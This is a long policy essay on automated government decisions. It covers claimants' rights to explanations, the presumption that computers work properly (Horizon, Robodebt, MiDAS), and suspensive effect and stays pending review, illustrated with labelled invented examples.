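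People sensibly take medicines that work for reasons nobody understands. Lazar argues that this doesn't show that only accuracy matters, because researchers can test a treatment in trials and patients can usually trust doctors, whose interests align with theirs. The benefits agency could test its program too, but it wants to recover money that the claimant wants to keep.

Christiano's view that people must be able to see that their society treats them as equals supports a similar requirement. An agency is supposed to carry out what the legislature decided. People can check that it does only if there is a reason that connects the law to the facts of the individual case, and they can see that reason. A system that works by statistical resemblance may have no such reason. If a program billed the claimant because people with similar jobs had often under-reported their wages, full disclosure would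 show only that the bill was not based on any finding about her own wages.

Brinkmann, in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, doubts that ordinary people can always find out whether power over them is legitimate. Injustice can make power illegitimate, and it can be hard to detect. For example, a subtle flaw in a program's data might cost a small group a few dollars a month for years before a statistician noticed. No explanation could guarantee that the public would discover every such flaw, but an agency can keep records and disclose what it knows so that it doesn't make flaws harder to detect than they have to be.

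### Judges, juries and private thoughts

Human decision-makers can be opaque too. Chomanski cites research on judges who set bail. The judges said they considered a complex set of factors, including the defendant's ties to the community, but in practice they followed the prosecutor's recommendation. If people accept rulings from judges whose stated reasons are unreliable, it may seem unfair to expect more of a program.

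Lazar responds that institutions can explain what procedure they followed, what evidence they used and who had the authority to decide. They do not need to report an official's private motives, which she may not fully understand herself. Stated reasons are also useful on appeal, even when they are not the real ones. If a judge justifies a ruling by citing a law that does not apply, a higher court can overturn it without knowing her real reasons.

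Juries are a harder case, because in English and American criminal trials they normally give no reasons. The European Court of Human Rights considered the issue in *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010), after a Belgian jury convicted Richard Taxquet of murdering a prominent politician. The court held that juries need not give reasons, but that a defendant must be able to understand the verdict, for instance from the indictment and precise questions the judge puts to the jury. Only four of the 32 questions in this case concerned Taxquet, and they were too vague to show which evidence had persuaded the jury. The court found his trial unfair.

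A jury does not explain its verdict, but the defendant has already heard the charge and the evidence and had a chance to answer them. The claimant is told she owes a debt, also without explanation, before she has had any hearing.

### What a person needs to know while she waits

Abiri argues that even accurate decisions seem arbitrary to people who cannot tell why a system made them. But the claimant can accept a decision provisionally without being persuaded by it. During the five months before the tribunal rules, she needs enough information to decide whether to appeal and on what grounds.

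Suppose the agency had explained in its letter that the program used wages of $2,000 a month for the past year, although she had reported $1,500, and that the agency was recovering half of the $6,000 difference, or $3,000. She would know at once to send in her payslips, or she might remember a second job she had forgotten to report and decide not to appeal. She would also need to know where to appeal and by what date, and all of this would fit on one page.

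Agencies sometimes have a good reason for secrecy, since people could evade a fraud check if they knew what triggered it. Lazar suggests that officials explain such systems to elected representatives, in private if necessary. That could satisfy the publicity requirement, but the claimant would still not know what case she had to answer. The agency can usually solve this problem by separating its reasons for checking a file from its reasons for the decision. It might keep secret why its software selected her for a check, but its demand for money relies on a wage figure and a rule, and it can normally disclose both without helping anyone cheat.

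### Explaining one decision and justifying the system

An explanation that helps the claimant may be of little use to the public. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* (*Journal of Politics*, 2025) criticises two common ways of explaining automated decisions. One is the counterfactual explanation, which tells a person what would have had to be different for her to get another result. For example, an agency might tell an applicant that it would have granted her a residence permit if her bank balance had been higher. She can act on this information, but she cannot use it to judge whether the rule is reasonable.

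Pamuk worries that such explanations also give the state more power over people. If a child protection agency used an algorithm to tell parents how to keep their child, the parents would have little choice but to follow the advice, even if it made no sense to them.

The other approach is to disclose how the model works. Pamuk thinks this mainly empowers experts, because ordinary people and most officials cannot interpret the information. These experts often work for the companies that build the systems. She proposes that officials instead give a "system-level justification", in which they publicly defend what they designed the system to achieve, how they traded one kind of error against another, and how the system affects different groups.

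Her clearest example comes from Britain, where the government cancelled school-leaving exams during the COVID-19 pandemic and used an algorithm to predict students' grades. The algorithm relied on each school's past results and on how teachers ranked their students. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools were marked down most. One of them might have learned from a counterfactual explanation that she needed a higher ranking in her school, but she would not have learned that the system put students at schools like hers at a disadvantage.

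The government explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results close to past averages, so the public could see which choices had led to the unequal results. After protests, the head of the exam regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned. Pamuk notes that the algorithm broke no law and met Lazar's procedural standards. In her view, the public was objecting to a political choice.

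Openness alone does not always lead to this kind of debate. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, published much of the data and methodology behind a tool that scores the risk of child maltreatment, and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased. Pamuk thinks the county should also have defended its goals and trade-offs in a public forum that affected families could reach.

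She makes a good case for judging the system as a whole, but that would not have helped a British student whose ranking someone had mistyped. The student needed to see her own data. Similarly, the claimant could not find the mistake about her wages in a public defence of the agency's overpayment policy.

The community, too, needs more than individual explanations. Engin and colleagues treat a community's capacity to understand and contest the systems that govern it as a separate condition of legitimacy, which individual rights to contest decisions do not guarantee. A thousand claimants could each win an appeal without anyone realising that the same fault had caused all of their debts. If the agency published the common causes of its mistakes, each claimant would also have a better idea of what to check.

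### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

EU data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that affect them significantly. The EU Court of Justice clarified this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet indicated that the customer was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet declined to explain the assessment fully, citing trade secrets.

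The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to the customer's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result could be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The judges linked this right to people's ability to contest automated decisions, and explanations matter for provisional acceptance for the same reason.

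However, a company or agency could comply with the ruling without revealing its mistake. If the agency told the claimant that she would owe nothing had her wages been 25% lower, she might not realise that it had used $2,000 a month instead of $1,500. She would also have to ask for the data, which the same law allows. The answer might come after the deadline for an appeal, because organisations normally have a month to respond and can sometimes take two more. Putting the explanation and the data in the original letter would avoid both problems.

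Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, which can also apply when a human took part in the decision. It covers decisions based on certain "high-risk" AI systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. A person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

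Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, but it may have little effect for now. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the main rules on these high-risk systems, including the rule that determines which systems count as high-risk, until 2 December 2027. An agency could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until then.

Even after that date, the claimant might not be able to use it. The Act's definition of AI is meant to exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people, and the one that handled her claim may be such a program. If so, she would have to rely on data protection law, even though the program would be among the easiest to explain.

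## The difference between a binding decision and a correct one

Under the presumption of validity, the claimant owes the agency $3,000 from 1 March, whether or not anyone thinks the figure is right. A court or agency applying the presumption of correctness, by contrast, takes a decision or record as true unless someone disproves it.

A presumption that a decision is valid is easily confused with a presumption that it is correct, because both help the agency while a dispute lasts, but only the second affects who wins at the tribunal. Suppose that on 15 August the agency produces only its letter, and the claimant, who has lost her payslips, can only say that she never earned that much. The presumption of validity explains why she has already paid $750, but the outcome now depends on which side has the burden of proof, meaning the duty to persuade the tribunal. That side loses if the evidence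 is missing or evenly balanced. If the agency has the burden, it loses because it has offered only its own assertion, whereas the claimant loses if the tribunal presumes that the figure is correct. A legal system can therefore make her pay while she waits and still require the agency to prove the debt at the hearing.

The opposite combination exists too. A bank's printout in a fraud trial binds nobody, but the court may presume that it is accurate.

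Even proof that a computer was working properly would not show that its decision was correct, so it also matters what exactly a court presumes. The program in the claimant's case may have run as its programmers intended and still have applied a rule that isn't in the statute or used another woman's wages.

### Horizon and the English presumption about computers

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, Fujitsu's accounting system, in its British branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches, and the Post Office expected them to cover any shortfall in their accounts. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office, which brought many of its own prosecutions, used the figures as evidence of theft, fraud and false accounting. Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* gives a total of more than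 900 wrongful prosecutions. Other bodies also prosecuted subpostmasters, including the benefits department. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the department brought about 100 cases with the Post Office's support and had still not finished reviewing them in July 2026.

English law used to be stricter about computer evidence. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party relying on a computer-produced document had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think misuse had made it inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the contents. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Since 2000 the courts have presumed that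 a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was not.

In principle, a defendant only has to show that the software may have been faulty, but the evidence for this usually consists of error logs and test results, which the other side holds. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* lists poor disclosure, cost and a lack of technical knowledge among the barriers.

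The courts' presumption that computers work properly grew out of an older one about mechanical instruments such as traffic lights. The comparison is poor because a broken traffic light usually looks broken to everyone at the junction, whereas an accounting program can handle a million transactions correctly and lose one when a connection drops at the wrong moment.

Nearly everyone involved deferred to Horizon, but for different reasons. Subpostmasters had little choice. They could ring a helpline, but to keep trading they had to pay the shortfall or accept it as a debt, and after 2005 the software no longer let them set a disputed sum aside. Some entered false figures to make the accounts balance, which exposed them to charges of false accounting. Investigators and prosecutors took the shortfall as proof that money was missing, and judges and juries mostly believed them. When the Court of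 Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it said the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on an unreliable system as a certain loss that the accused had to disprove. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

If the rule had required compliance but not belief, a subpostmaster could have paid under protest, with the shortfall marked as disputed, and the Post Office could not have treated her payment as an admission. She might still have gone without the money for months. The rule would have made a larger difference in the criminal courts, which should not accept a reported shortfall provisionally. A court may convict only if it is sure of guilt, so it needs evidence that the money went missing.

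According to the technology news site DIGIT, the British government blames the injustices on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argues that no change to the presumption that computers are reliable would protect against parties who mislead a court. This is partly right, since a dishonest prosecutor could swear that a computer works even without the presumption. But the presumption encouraged concealment. A prosecutor who has to prove that a system is reliable weakens the case by withholding the test records, while one who can rely on the presumption has a strong incentive to withhold them.

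Section 69 did not guarantee a correct verdict either. Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, described a postmistress in Northumberland whom the Post Office prosecuted in 1998, when the section was still in force. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026) records that she received the letter overturning her conviction only days before he spoke in February 2026. At the time, the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, a faulty program some branches used before Horizon.

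Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence in January 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed reinstating section 69, and in March she offered a milder scheme, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). She withdrew both after the minister, Baroness Levitt, engaged with her concerns. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner, understood that Levitt meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. The committee that writes those rules did not discuss computer evidence in June, according to its minutes (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026*, 2026). Its next set of amendments, mostly in force since 5 October, did not change the parts on disclosure, expert evidence and hearsay, so the presumption still stood in the autumn. The committee also noted in June that its rules cannot determine whether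 expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The same limit might prevent it from abolishing the presumption, though it could probably require more disclosure.

### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Under Robodebt, which ran at full scale from 2016 to 2019, the government took a person's yearly earnings from tax records, averaged them across the fortnights, and claimed back any benefits above what someone earning that average would have received.

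In an invented example with simplified rates, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, and a recipient loses 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. A woman works for the first half of the year without claiming, then loses her job and claims for 13 fortnights.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$1,600 | A$0 |
| Benefit she received per fortnight | A$0 | A$550 |
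| Earnings after averaging | A$800 | A$800 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | No claim | A$200 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | 13 × A$350 = A$4,550 |

She earned A$20,800 over the year, an average of A$800 for each of 26 fortnights. On that income she would have been due 550 − 0.5 × (800 − 100), or A$200, per fortnight. She now has a debt of A$4,550, although every payment she received was correct.

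Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned a steady A$800. It also gives the right total for someone on the benefit all year whose earnings vary but stay between A$100 and A$1,200 a fortnight, because in that range each extra dollar reduces her benefit by 50 cents. But many people claim unemployment benefits because their earnings have just stopped. Terry Carney, a law professor, points out in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the departments already held data showing that recipients' incomes were often unstable (Carney 2026).

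The government presumed that averaged income proved a debt. The computers worked as programmed, so a presumption that they were working properly would have been true but irrelevant. Before Robodebt, staff asked employers for payroll records when the data did not match. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find their payslips, sometimes from five or more years earlier, and if they did not, the government used the average. Carney lists this reversal of the burden of proof among the scheme's legal defects, along with the averaging itself and the lack of any evidence that could support the debts.

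The scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. A further settlement in 2025 cost A$548.5 million, and Carney puts the total at A$2.4 billion.

Some recipients won appeals long before the scheme ended. Carney, then a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in March 2017 that averaged earnings did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal to the tribunal's upper level, which published its decisions. It obeyed the ruling in that one case and went on averaging other recipients' income. Other members made similar rulings, but these and Carney's were unpublished, so later recipients did not know about them. When Madeleine Masterton took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which left the court nothing to decide. The government did not concede that such a debt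 was unlawful until the next case, Deanna Amato's, in November 2019.

In a sense the department itself complied without believing, since it treated each ruling as binding but none as correct. A litigant who loses may do that while she appeals, but the department neither appealed nor reconsidered, and it had power over hundreds of thousands of people in the same position as those the rulings concerned.

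The recipients deferred because they were afraid, could not find their payslips, or assumed the government had checked. A rule that paying a debt does not concede that it is owed would have helped those who wanted to contest their debts later, but it would have changed much more if officials had followed it. An official who treated the average as a reason to make enquiries rather than a finding would have had to ask an employer for the fortnightly figures. In the invented case, she would then have closed the file.

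### MiDAS and the finding of fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, and used it to look for fraud in unemployment claims. The software compared claims with employers' reports. In some cases it spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks, much as the Australian government did with a year's earnings. When it found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they did not reply within about ten days, the software could issue a finding of fraud without human involvement. The penalty was up to four times the sum in dispute, plus interest, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

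The agency later re-examined its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them without staff involvement, and 85% of these were wrong (an earlier review of 22,427 automated findings had put the error rate at 93%). Staff had some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong. Altogether, the agency had falsely accused people of fraud about 44,000 times. Some of them may have been overpaid because of an honest mistake, but fraud requires an intention to deceive, and a mismatch between two records is weak evidence of that intention.

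Grant Bauserman was one of those accused. In December 2014 the agency told him he owed nearly $20,000. It took his tax refunds the following year and later withdrew the accusation. He sued for himself and others in September 2015, arguing that the agency had taken their property without due process. The state replied that he was too late because he had not given notice of his claim within six months of the fraud finding. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the six months began when the agency took his money, not when it issued the finding. In 2022 it held, four to three, that people could claim damages from the state for such a violation of the Michigan constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

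Most claimants deferred to MiDAS only by not responding, and many did not know that a response was expected. The agency deferred deliberately, since it had set up the software to issue a finding when a claimant did not respond. Employers and tax officials who handed over the money were entitled to assume that the finding was valid.

Compliance without belief would have made the clearest difference here. An agency that is unsure whether a person owes $500 can still collect it, but it cannot honestly call her a fraud while unsure whether she lied. If Michigan had separated the two questions, it might still have collected some money that it had to return, but it would have had no basis for the accusations or the fourfold penalties until someone had looked for evidence of dishonesty.

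### One fault in thousands of files

Colleagues have a fair chance of noticing a clerk's mistake because the bad file looks unlike the others. A faulty program repeats its mistake, so an official who compares the bad files is reassured to find that they agree. Calo and Citron describe a Colorado benefits system that ran on more than 900 rules that had never gone through public consultation. It ended the health cover of breast cancer patients by applying income and asset limits that appeared in no federal or state law. A caseworker who compared two patients' files would have found the same limit in both.

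Officials also tend to count people who do not complain as evidence that a program works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency sends out 10,000 bills and does not know whether its program is sound, with 1% of bills wrong, or faulty, with 80% wrong. Contesting a bill is hard, so only 5% of people with wrong bills do it, along with 2% of people with correct ones. Then 9,797 bills go uncontested if the program is sound, and 9,560 if it is faulty. An uncontested bill is therefore almost no evidence that the program works, but an official might easily treat each one as a small confirmation and more than 9,000 of them as proof.

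The contested bills are much better evidence of whether the program is sound. If tribunals always decide correctly, recipients win 5 of 203 appeals when the program is sound and 400 of 440 when it is faulty. The Australian department had results of this kind from 2017 but treated each one as a single person's case rather than as evidence about the program.

The Post Office went further and used its successes as evidence that Horizon was reliable. Helpline staff often told subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble with it. At her 2010 theft trial, Seema Misra blamed the software. After the jury convicted her, a Post Office lawyer wrote that he hoped the case would discourage others from attacking Horizon. Guilty pleas also counted as evidence, although some defendants had pleaded guilty to false accounting because prosecutors then dropped a theft charge. Each conviction made Horizon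 look more reliable to the next court, but the convictions were not independent evidence because they all rested on the same unexamined software.

An individual cannot break this circle by obeying or disobeying. The claimant does not know how many others received the same kind of letter, but the agency does, and it can re-examine a random sample of its decisions, including uncontested ones. In Michigan, this kind of re-examination revealed the scale of the errors.

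### When it is reasonable to presume that software is right

Abolishing every presumption of this kind would slow the courts. Levitt told the House of Lords that criminal courts see computer evidence every day, including text messages, vehicle licensing records and notes from doctors' surgeries, and that a broad return to section 69 could bring the courts to a standstill, according to Parallel Parliament. Most of this material is accurate, and the parties seldom dispute it. If a prosecutor had to call a software engineer to prove that a phone displays messages in the right order, trials would take longer and hardly any verdicts would change. Benefit tribunals would face the same delays if they required similar proof for bank statements.

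However, software's reliability in routine cases is limited evidence that a disputed figure is correct, because courts do not see routine cases. Suppose 10,000 branches each draw up 12 accounts a year, and the software creates a false shortfall in one account in every thousand. Although 99.9% of accounts are free of this error, there are still 120 false shortfalls a year. If thefts cause another 60, two thirds of the shortfalls that investigators see are false. A good general record is weaker evidence for a disputed figure when the crime is rarer.

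Several proposals try to keep the savings while avoiding the injustice. Levitt suggested that the case for change was stronger where a conviction rests solely or mainly on computer evidence. The Ministry of Justice would distinguish evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, from evidence that a device only records, such as emails and photographs. It put breathalyser readings in the second group, which seems wrong, since a breathalyser calculates its result. A better reason to trust breathalysers is that the government tests and approves each model before the police may use it.

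Chakrabarti's March amendment would instead let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This would avoid any extra burden for text messages. But Baroness Kidron asked in the debate how a person could make her case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence (Parallel Parliament). People can make little use of a right to challenge evidence unless they get disclosure first.

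In *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021), the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed that the party relying on a system should first disclose its known faults, its record of changes and the results of any audits. If these gave reason for doubt, that party would have to prove that the faults had not affected the evidence. Organisations that run software competently keep such records anyway, so disclosure should take them little effort. If an organisation has no records, the court has good reason not to presume that its system worked properly. PROBabLE Futures, an academic project on AI in criminal justice, considers both section 69 and the present rule outdated, because police now use models whose outputs are only probabilities. It recommends three tiers of scrutiny for different types of system, with the burden on the prosecution. This seems sensible, since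 a face-matching model can work exactly as designed and still identify the wrong person.

American judges have considered a similar rule. Under the proposed Rule 707, a party offering machine-generated evidence without an expert witness would have to meet the standards for expert testimony. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to recommend the rule yet and planned to study it further (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2026). Other countries already require more than England does. Arbuthnot read out a letter in which Levitt told him that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that Germany expects systems to pass formal tests, and that India has a strict statutory procedure for authenticating it. He added that their criminal courts still functioned.

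A benefits agency could adopt the same approach without waiting for legislation. It could rely on its wage data when it first writes to the claimant, because the data are usually right and most people will agree with them. Once she sends a payslip that contradicts the figure, or gives any other specific reason to doubt it, the agency should stop presuming the figure is correct. It should then have to show where the figure came from, what faults it knows of in the program, and whether other people have won appeals on the same point. She would keep losing $150 a month under the presumption of validity until the agency withdrew the decision or the tribunal ruled, but the agency would lose the case if it could not produce those records by 15 August.

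## Who bears the cost of error while review is pending

A decision can be valid before it is carried out. A legislature could make the claimant's debt binding from 1 March but forbid the agency to collect it until the tribunal had ruled. She would legally owe the $3,000 but keep her full benefit, and deductions would start in August if she lost then. Lawyers say a challenge has suspensive effect when lodging it stops a decision from being carried out until the challenge is decided.

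If the agency starts the deductions at once and the figure is wrong, the claimant goes without money she was due. If the agency waits for the review and the figure is right, it gets its money late and may not recover all of it.

### Suspensive effect in Germany

Under section 80 of Germany's Code of Administrative Court Procedure, a person who objects to a decision, or asks a court to annul it, normally suspends it. She does not have to show that she is likely to win.

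In the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's translation, the exceptions include demands for public charges, such as fees and local taxes, and urgent measures by police officers. The current German text, from the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz (2026), also excludes third parties' challenges to certain transport and mobile phone projects. Other statutes can add exceptions. *Chapter 9. Court proceedings. Asylum Act (Germany)*, for example, limits suspensive effect to listed types of asylum case.

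An authority can also order that a particular decision take effect immediately, but except in emergencies it has to explain in writing why that decision can't wait. A standard paragraph that a program adds to every letter would hardly meet that requirement.

Where an exception applies, the person can still ask for a suspension. An authority should suspend a public charge if its lawfulness is in serious doubt, or if paying would cause unreasonable hardship that no overriding public interest requires. A court can also suspend a decision, and can require a deposit in return. It can also reverse steps the authority has already taken.

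Most benefit disputes go to separate social courts. The statute governing those courts applies the same rule, with exceptions for many cuts to current benefits. A German claimant might therefore be able to stop an agency from collecting an old overpayment, but not from reducing what it pays her next month.

### Asking a court for a stay

In the United States and England, a decision usually operates despite a challenge, and the person has to ask for a stay, an order that pauses it. Jean Marc Nken, a Cameroonian, asked for one so that the American government could not deport him before a court had considered his case. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the justices told lower courts to apply four traditional factors, which Blackman (2013) quotes in full:

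1. how strong the applicant's case is
2. whether he will suffer irreparable harm without a stay
3. whether a stay would seriously harm other parties
4. what the public interest requires.

The justices treated the first two factors as the most important. They also said that judges could not assume that the hardship to someone facing deportation outweighed everything else. One reason was that deportation was not always irreparable, because the government had assured them that people who won their cases after being deported could come back. In 2012 the government wrote to the Court to admit that it had overstated how reliably it returned people it had wrongly deported, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nken v. Holder*. An agency that defends enforcing its decisions before review by promising to undo its mistakes should have to show how often it does so.

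English judges can also order a stay. They generally ask whether the challenge raises a serious issue and which side would suffer more if the interim order proved mistaken.

The German and Anglo-American rules could lead to the same result in a case that a judge examines closely, but most small cases never get that far. A German who lodges an objection gets the pause automatically, whereas an American has to make a second application and argue that she will probably win, perhaps before seeing the agency's evidence. Few people would do that to save $750. Judges' decisions can also be hard to predict. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, notes that the Supreme Court rarely explains its emergency rulings on stays.

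### Paying and obeying first

Tax authorities in many countries can collect a disputed tax before the appeal, a rule known as "pay now, argue later". The Constitutional Court of South Africa upheld a version of it in *Metcash Trading Ltd v Commissioner for the South African Revenue Service* in 2000. The usual defence is that taxpayers would otherwise bring hopeless appeals to postpone payment, and that the state can refund a wrongly collected tax with interest. Americans, by contrast, can generally dispute an income tax bill in the Tax Court before paying it.

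The same defence is weaker for benefit debts. The claimant would also gain from delay, but the agency will still be paying her a benefit in August and can start deducting then. If it deducts in May and the review later finds an error, a refund in August will come too late to help with her May rent.

American labour arbitrators apply a similar rule, known as "obey now, grieve later". Harry Shulman, who settled disputes between Ford and its union, explained it in a 1944 decision. A worker who thinks an order breaches the union agreement should normally do the work and then file a grievance, because production can't stop for every argument. He may refuse if the order is criminal or unusually dangerous. If he wins the grievance, the company can usually make up the difference in pay.

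This rule covers orders, so it is of little use to a driver whose account a platform has closed, who is willing to work but has no order to obey. When an arbitrator overturns a union worker's dismissal, the worker commonly gets back his job and lost wages, but most platform drivers have no union contract that provides for this.

### Two hearings, before and after

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking someone's property without due process of law. In two cases about benefits, judges had to decide whether this entitled a person to a hearing before her payments stopped or only afterwards.

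New York City used to give welfare recipients seven days' notice before it stopped their payments. They could reply in writing, but they could not argue their case in person until the money had stopped. In 1970, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that the city had to hold a hearing before payments stopped. The city had to give recipients its reasons in advance and let them question adverse witnesses and present their case orally. The hearing did not have to resemble a trial, and the city did not have to provide a lawyer.

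Justice Brennan's main reason was that stopping the aid could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits", as he wrote in a passage that the Constitutional Law Reporter reproduces. Someone who has to spend each day looking for food is also less able to fight the decision. Brennan accepted that the state had a legitimate interest in protecting public funds, but in the lines quoted by the NCLEJ, an American welfare-rights organisation, he gave more weight to the recipient's need.

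George Eldridge began receiving disability benefits in 1968. In March 1972 he filled in a questionnaire from the state agency that monitored his condition. The agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, concluded that he could work again, and invited him to respond. He disagreed in writing, but his payments stopped. Lower courts ruled that he should have had a hearing first. According to a Social Security Administration summary of the case, the trial judge saw no difference between his interest in uninterrupted payments and a welfare recipient's.

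In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It held that courts should consider three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much further safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

On the first factor, the majority noted that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on poverty, so a recipient might have savings or other income. On the second, they thought doctors' written reports were more reliable than the disputed evidence about conduct and credibility common in welfare cases. Eldridge could also see a summary of the evidence and answer it in writing, and he would get full back payment if he won later. On the third, hearings for everyone would cost money, as would benefits paid to ineligible people while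 they waited.

The first reason is the least convincing. Brennan pointed out in dissent that after the payments stopped, Eldridge's family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and had to sleep in one bed. Back payment would restore the money but would not get the house back, and the majority acknowledged that a recipient could wait more than a year for a final decision.

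The parties disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes. Later decision-makers reversed 58.6% of one group of appealed decisions, but 3.3% of all decisions to refuse or stop benefits. Neither figure is the true error rate, because the first leaves out unappealed decisions and the second counts them all as correct.

A later case, *Califano v. Yamasaki* (1979), is closer to the claimant's. It involved people whom the Social Security Administration said it had overpaid. The Supreme Court interpreted the statute to require an oral hearing before the agency recovered money from people who asked it to forgive the debt, because that decision could depend on whether they were at fault. People who only disputed the amount had no right to an oral hearing, since the agency could usually check the records on paper. A written review would suit the claimant well if a competent clerk compared her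 payslips with the program's wage data before the first deduction. That check, done in March, would probably protect her better than an oral hearing five months later.

### What automation does to the three factors

Automation can make a person lose money more suddenly, though it does not change how much she needs it. A program can stop a payment within seconds of finding a mismatch. If other agencies or companies receive the program's output, she may lose something else the same day, such as help with her rent. The private interest then includes losses that the first agency never considered.

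Automation changes the second factor more. In *Mathews* the majority relied on medical reports that named doctors had written about Eldridge himself. A person given only an unexplained figure has little to respond to in a written reply. The majority also assumed that errors were scattered among individual cases, but Robodebt's errors were not.

However, an agency can test a program on past cases before it takes anyone's money, which lets it estimate the risk of error much better than the judges could in 1976. It can also measure how much each extra safeguard would reduce that risk. HMRC's pilot showed how many matches a payroll check could rule out in advance.

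Automation both strengthens and weakens the government's interest in limiting hearings. Hearings seem expensive when a program can make decisions at almost no cost, and a program that issues 50,000 decisions in a week could lead to more appeals than the tribunals can handle. But much of that burden comes from the agency's choice to issue decisions so quickly. It would be odd if an agency could reduce people's right to a hearing by making more decisions than it could hear appeals about.

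Software also makes it cheaper to delay a deduction. An agency can program its system to send a letter, wait 30 days, cancel the deduction if the person replies, and calculate any refund. An administrator in 1976 would have needed clerks to track those dates. The cost of hearings has not fallen as much, so an agency with limited funds might do better to give everyone a month's notice and a quick check of the data.

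### Comparing two kinds of mistake

A simple rule captures much of what these judges were weighing. Let *p* be the chance that a decision is wrong, *W* the harm done by enforcing a wrong decision until review, and *D* the harm done by delaying a right one. Enforcing at once does needless harm only when the decision is wrong, so its expected harm is *pW*. Waiting does harm only when the decision is right, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*)*D*. The decision should operate at once only if

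*pW* < (1 − *p*)*D*, which is the same as *p* < *D* / (*D* + *W*).

In an invented example, a platform's software suspects a driver of fraud, and review takes two weeks. Suspending him during that time costs him €1,400 in earnings if the suspicion is false, while leaving his account open costs other people €300 if it is true. Immediate suspension is justified only if the chance of error is below 300/1,700, or about 18%. With a 10% chance of error, the expected cost is €140 for suspending him and €270 for waiting, so the platform should suspend him. With a 30% chance, the expected costs are €420 and €210, so it should wait.

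The first *Nken* factor concerns *p*, and the others concern the harm on each side. Judge Richard Posner proposed a very similar formula for temporary court orders in *American Hospital Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd.* (1986). A colleague dissented, objecting to using a formula for this kind of judgement.

The chance of error also depends on whether the person has objected. Suppose the platform suspends 1,000 drivers and is wrong about 100 of them. The error rate is 10%, so suspending them all on the first day passes the test. If 80 of the innocent drivers and 90 of the 900 fraudsters then complain, 47% of those who complained are innocent. The platform should reopen those 170 accounts while it investigates, even though its software has not changed.

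But if a complaint automatically reopened an account, every fraudster would have a reason to complain. If all 900 did, only 80 of the 980 complainants, about 8%, would be innocent, and there would again be a good case for keeping the accounts closed. This is the best argument against automatic suspensive effect. A quick look at each complaint would solve most of the problem, because a driver who sends a photograph of the closed road he had to avoid is much less likely to be a fraudster than one who sends nothing.

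The rule also applies to the claimant. If the agency postponed all its deductions by five months, it would lose about $63 in interest on the $3,000 at 5% a year. If wrongful deductions would cost her $400 in late fees and borrowing, on top of the $750 the agency would refund, the threshold is 63/463, or about 14%. To justify deducting before review, the agency would need to know that fewer than one in seven of its disputed figures were wrong.

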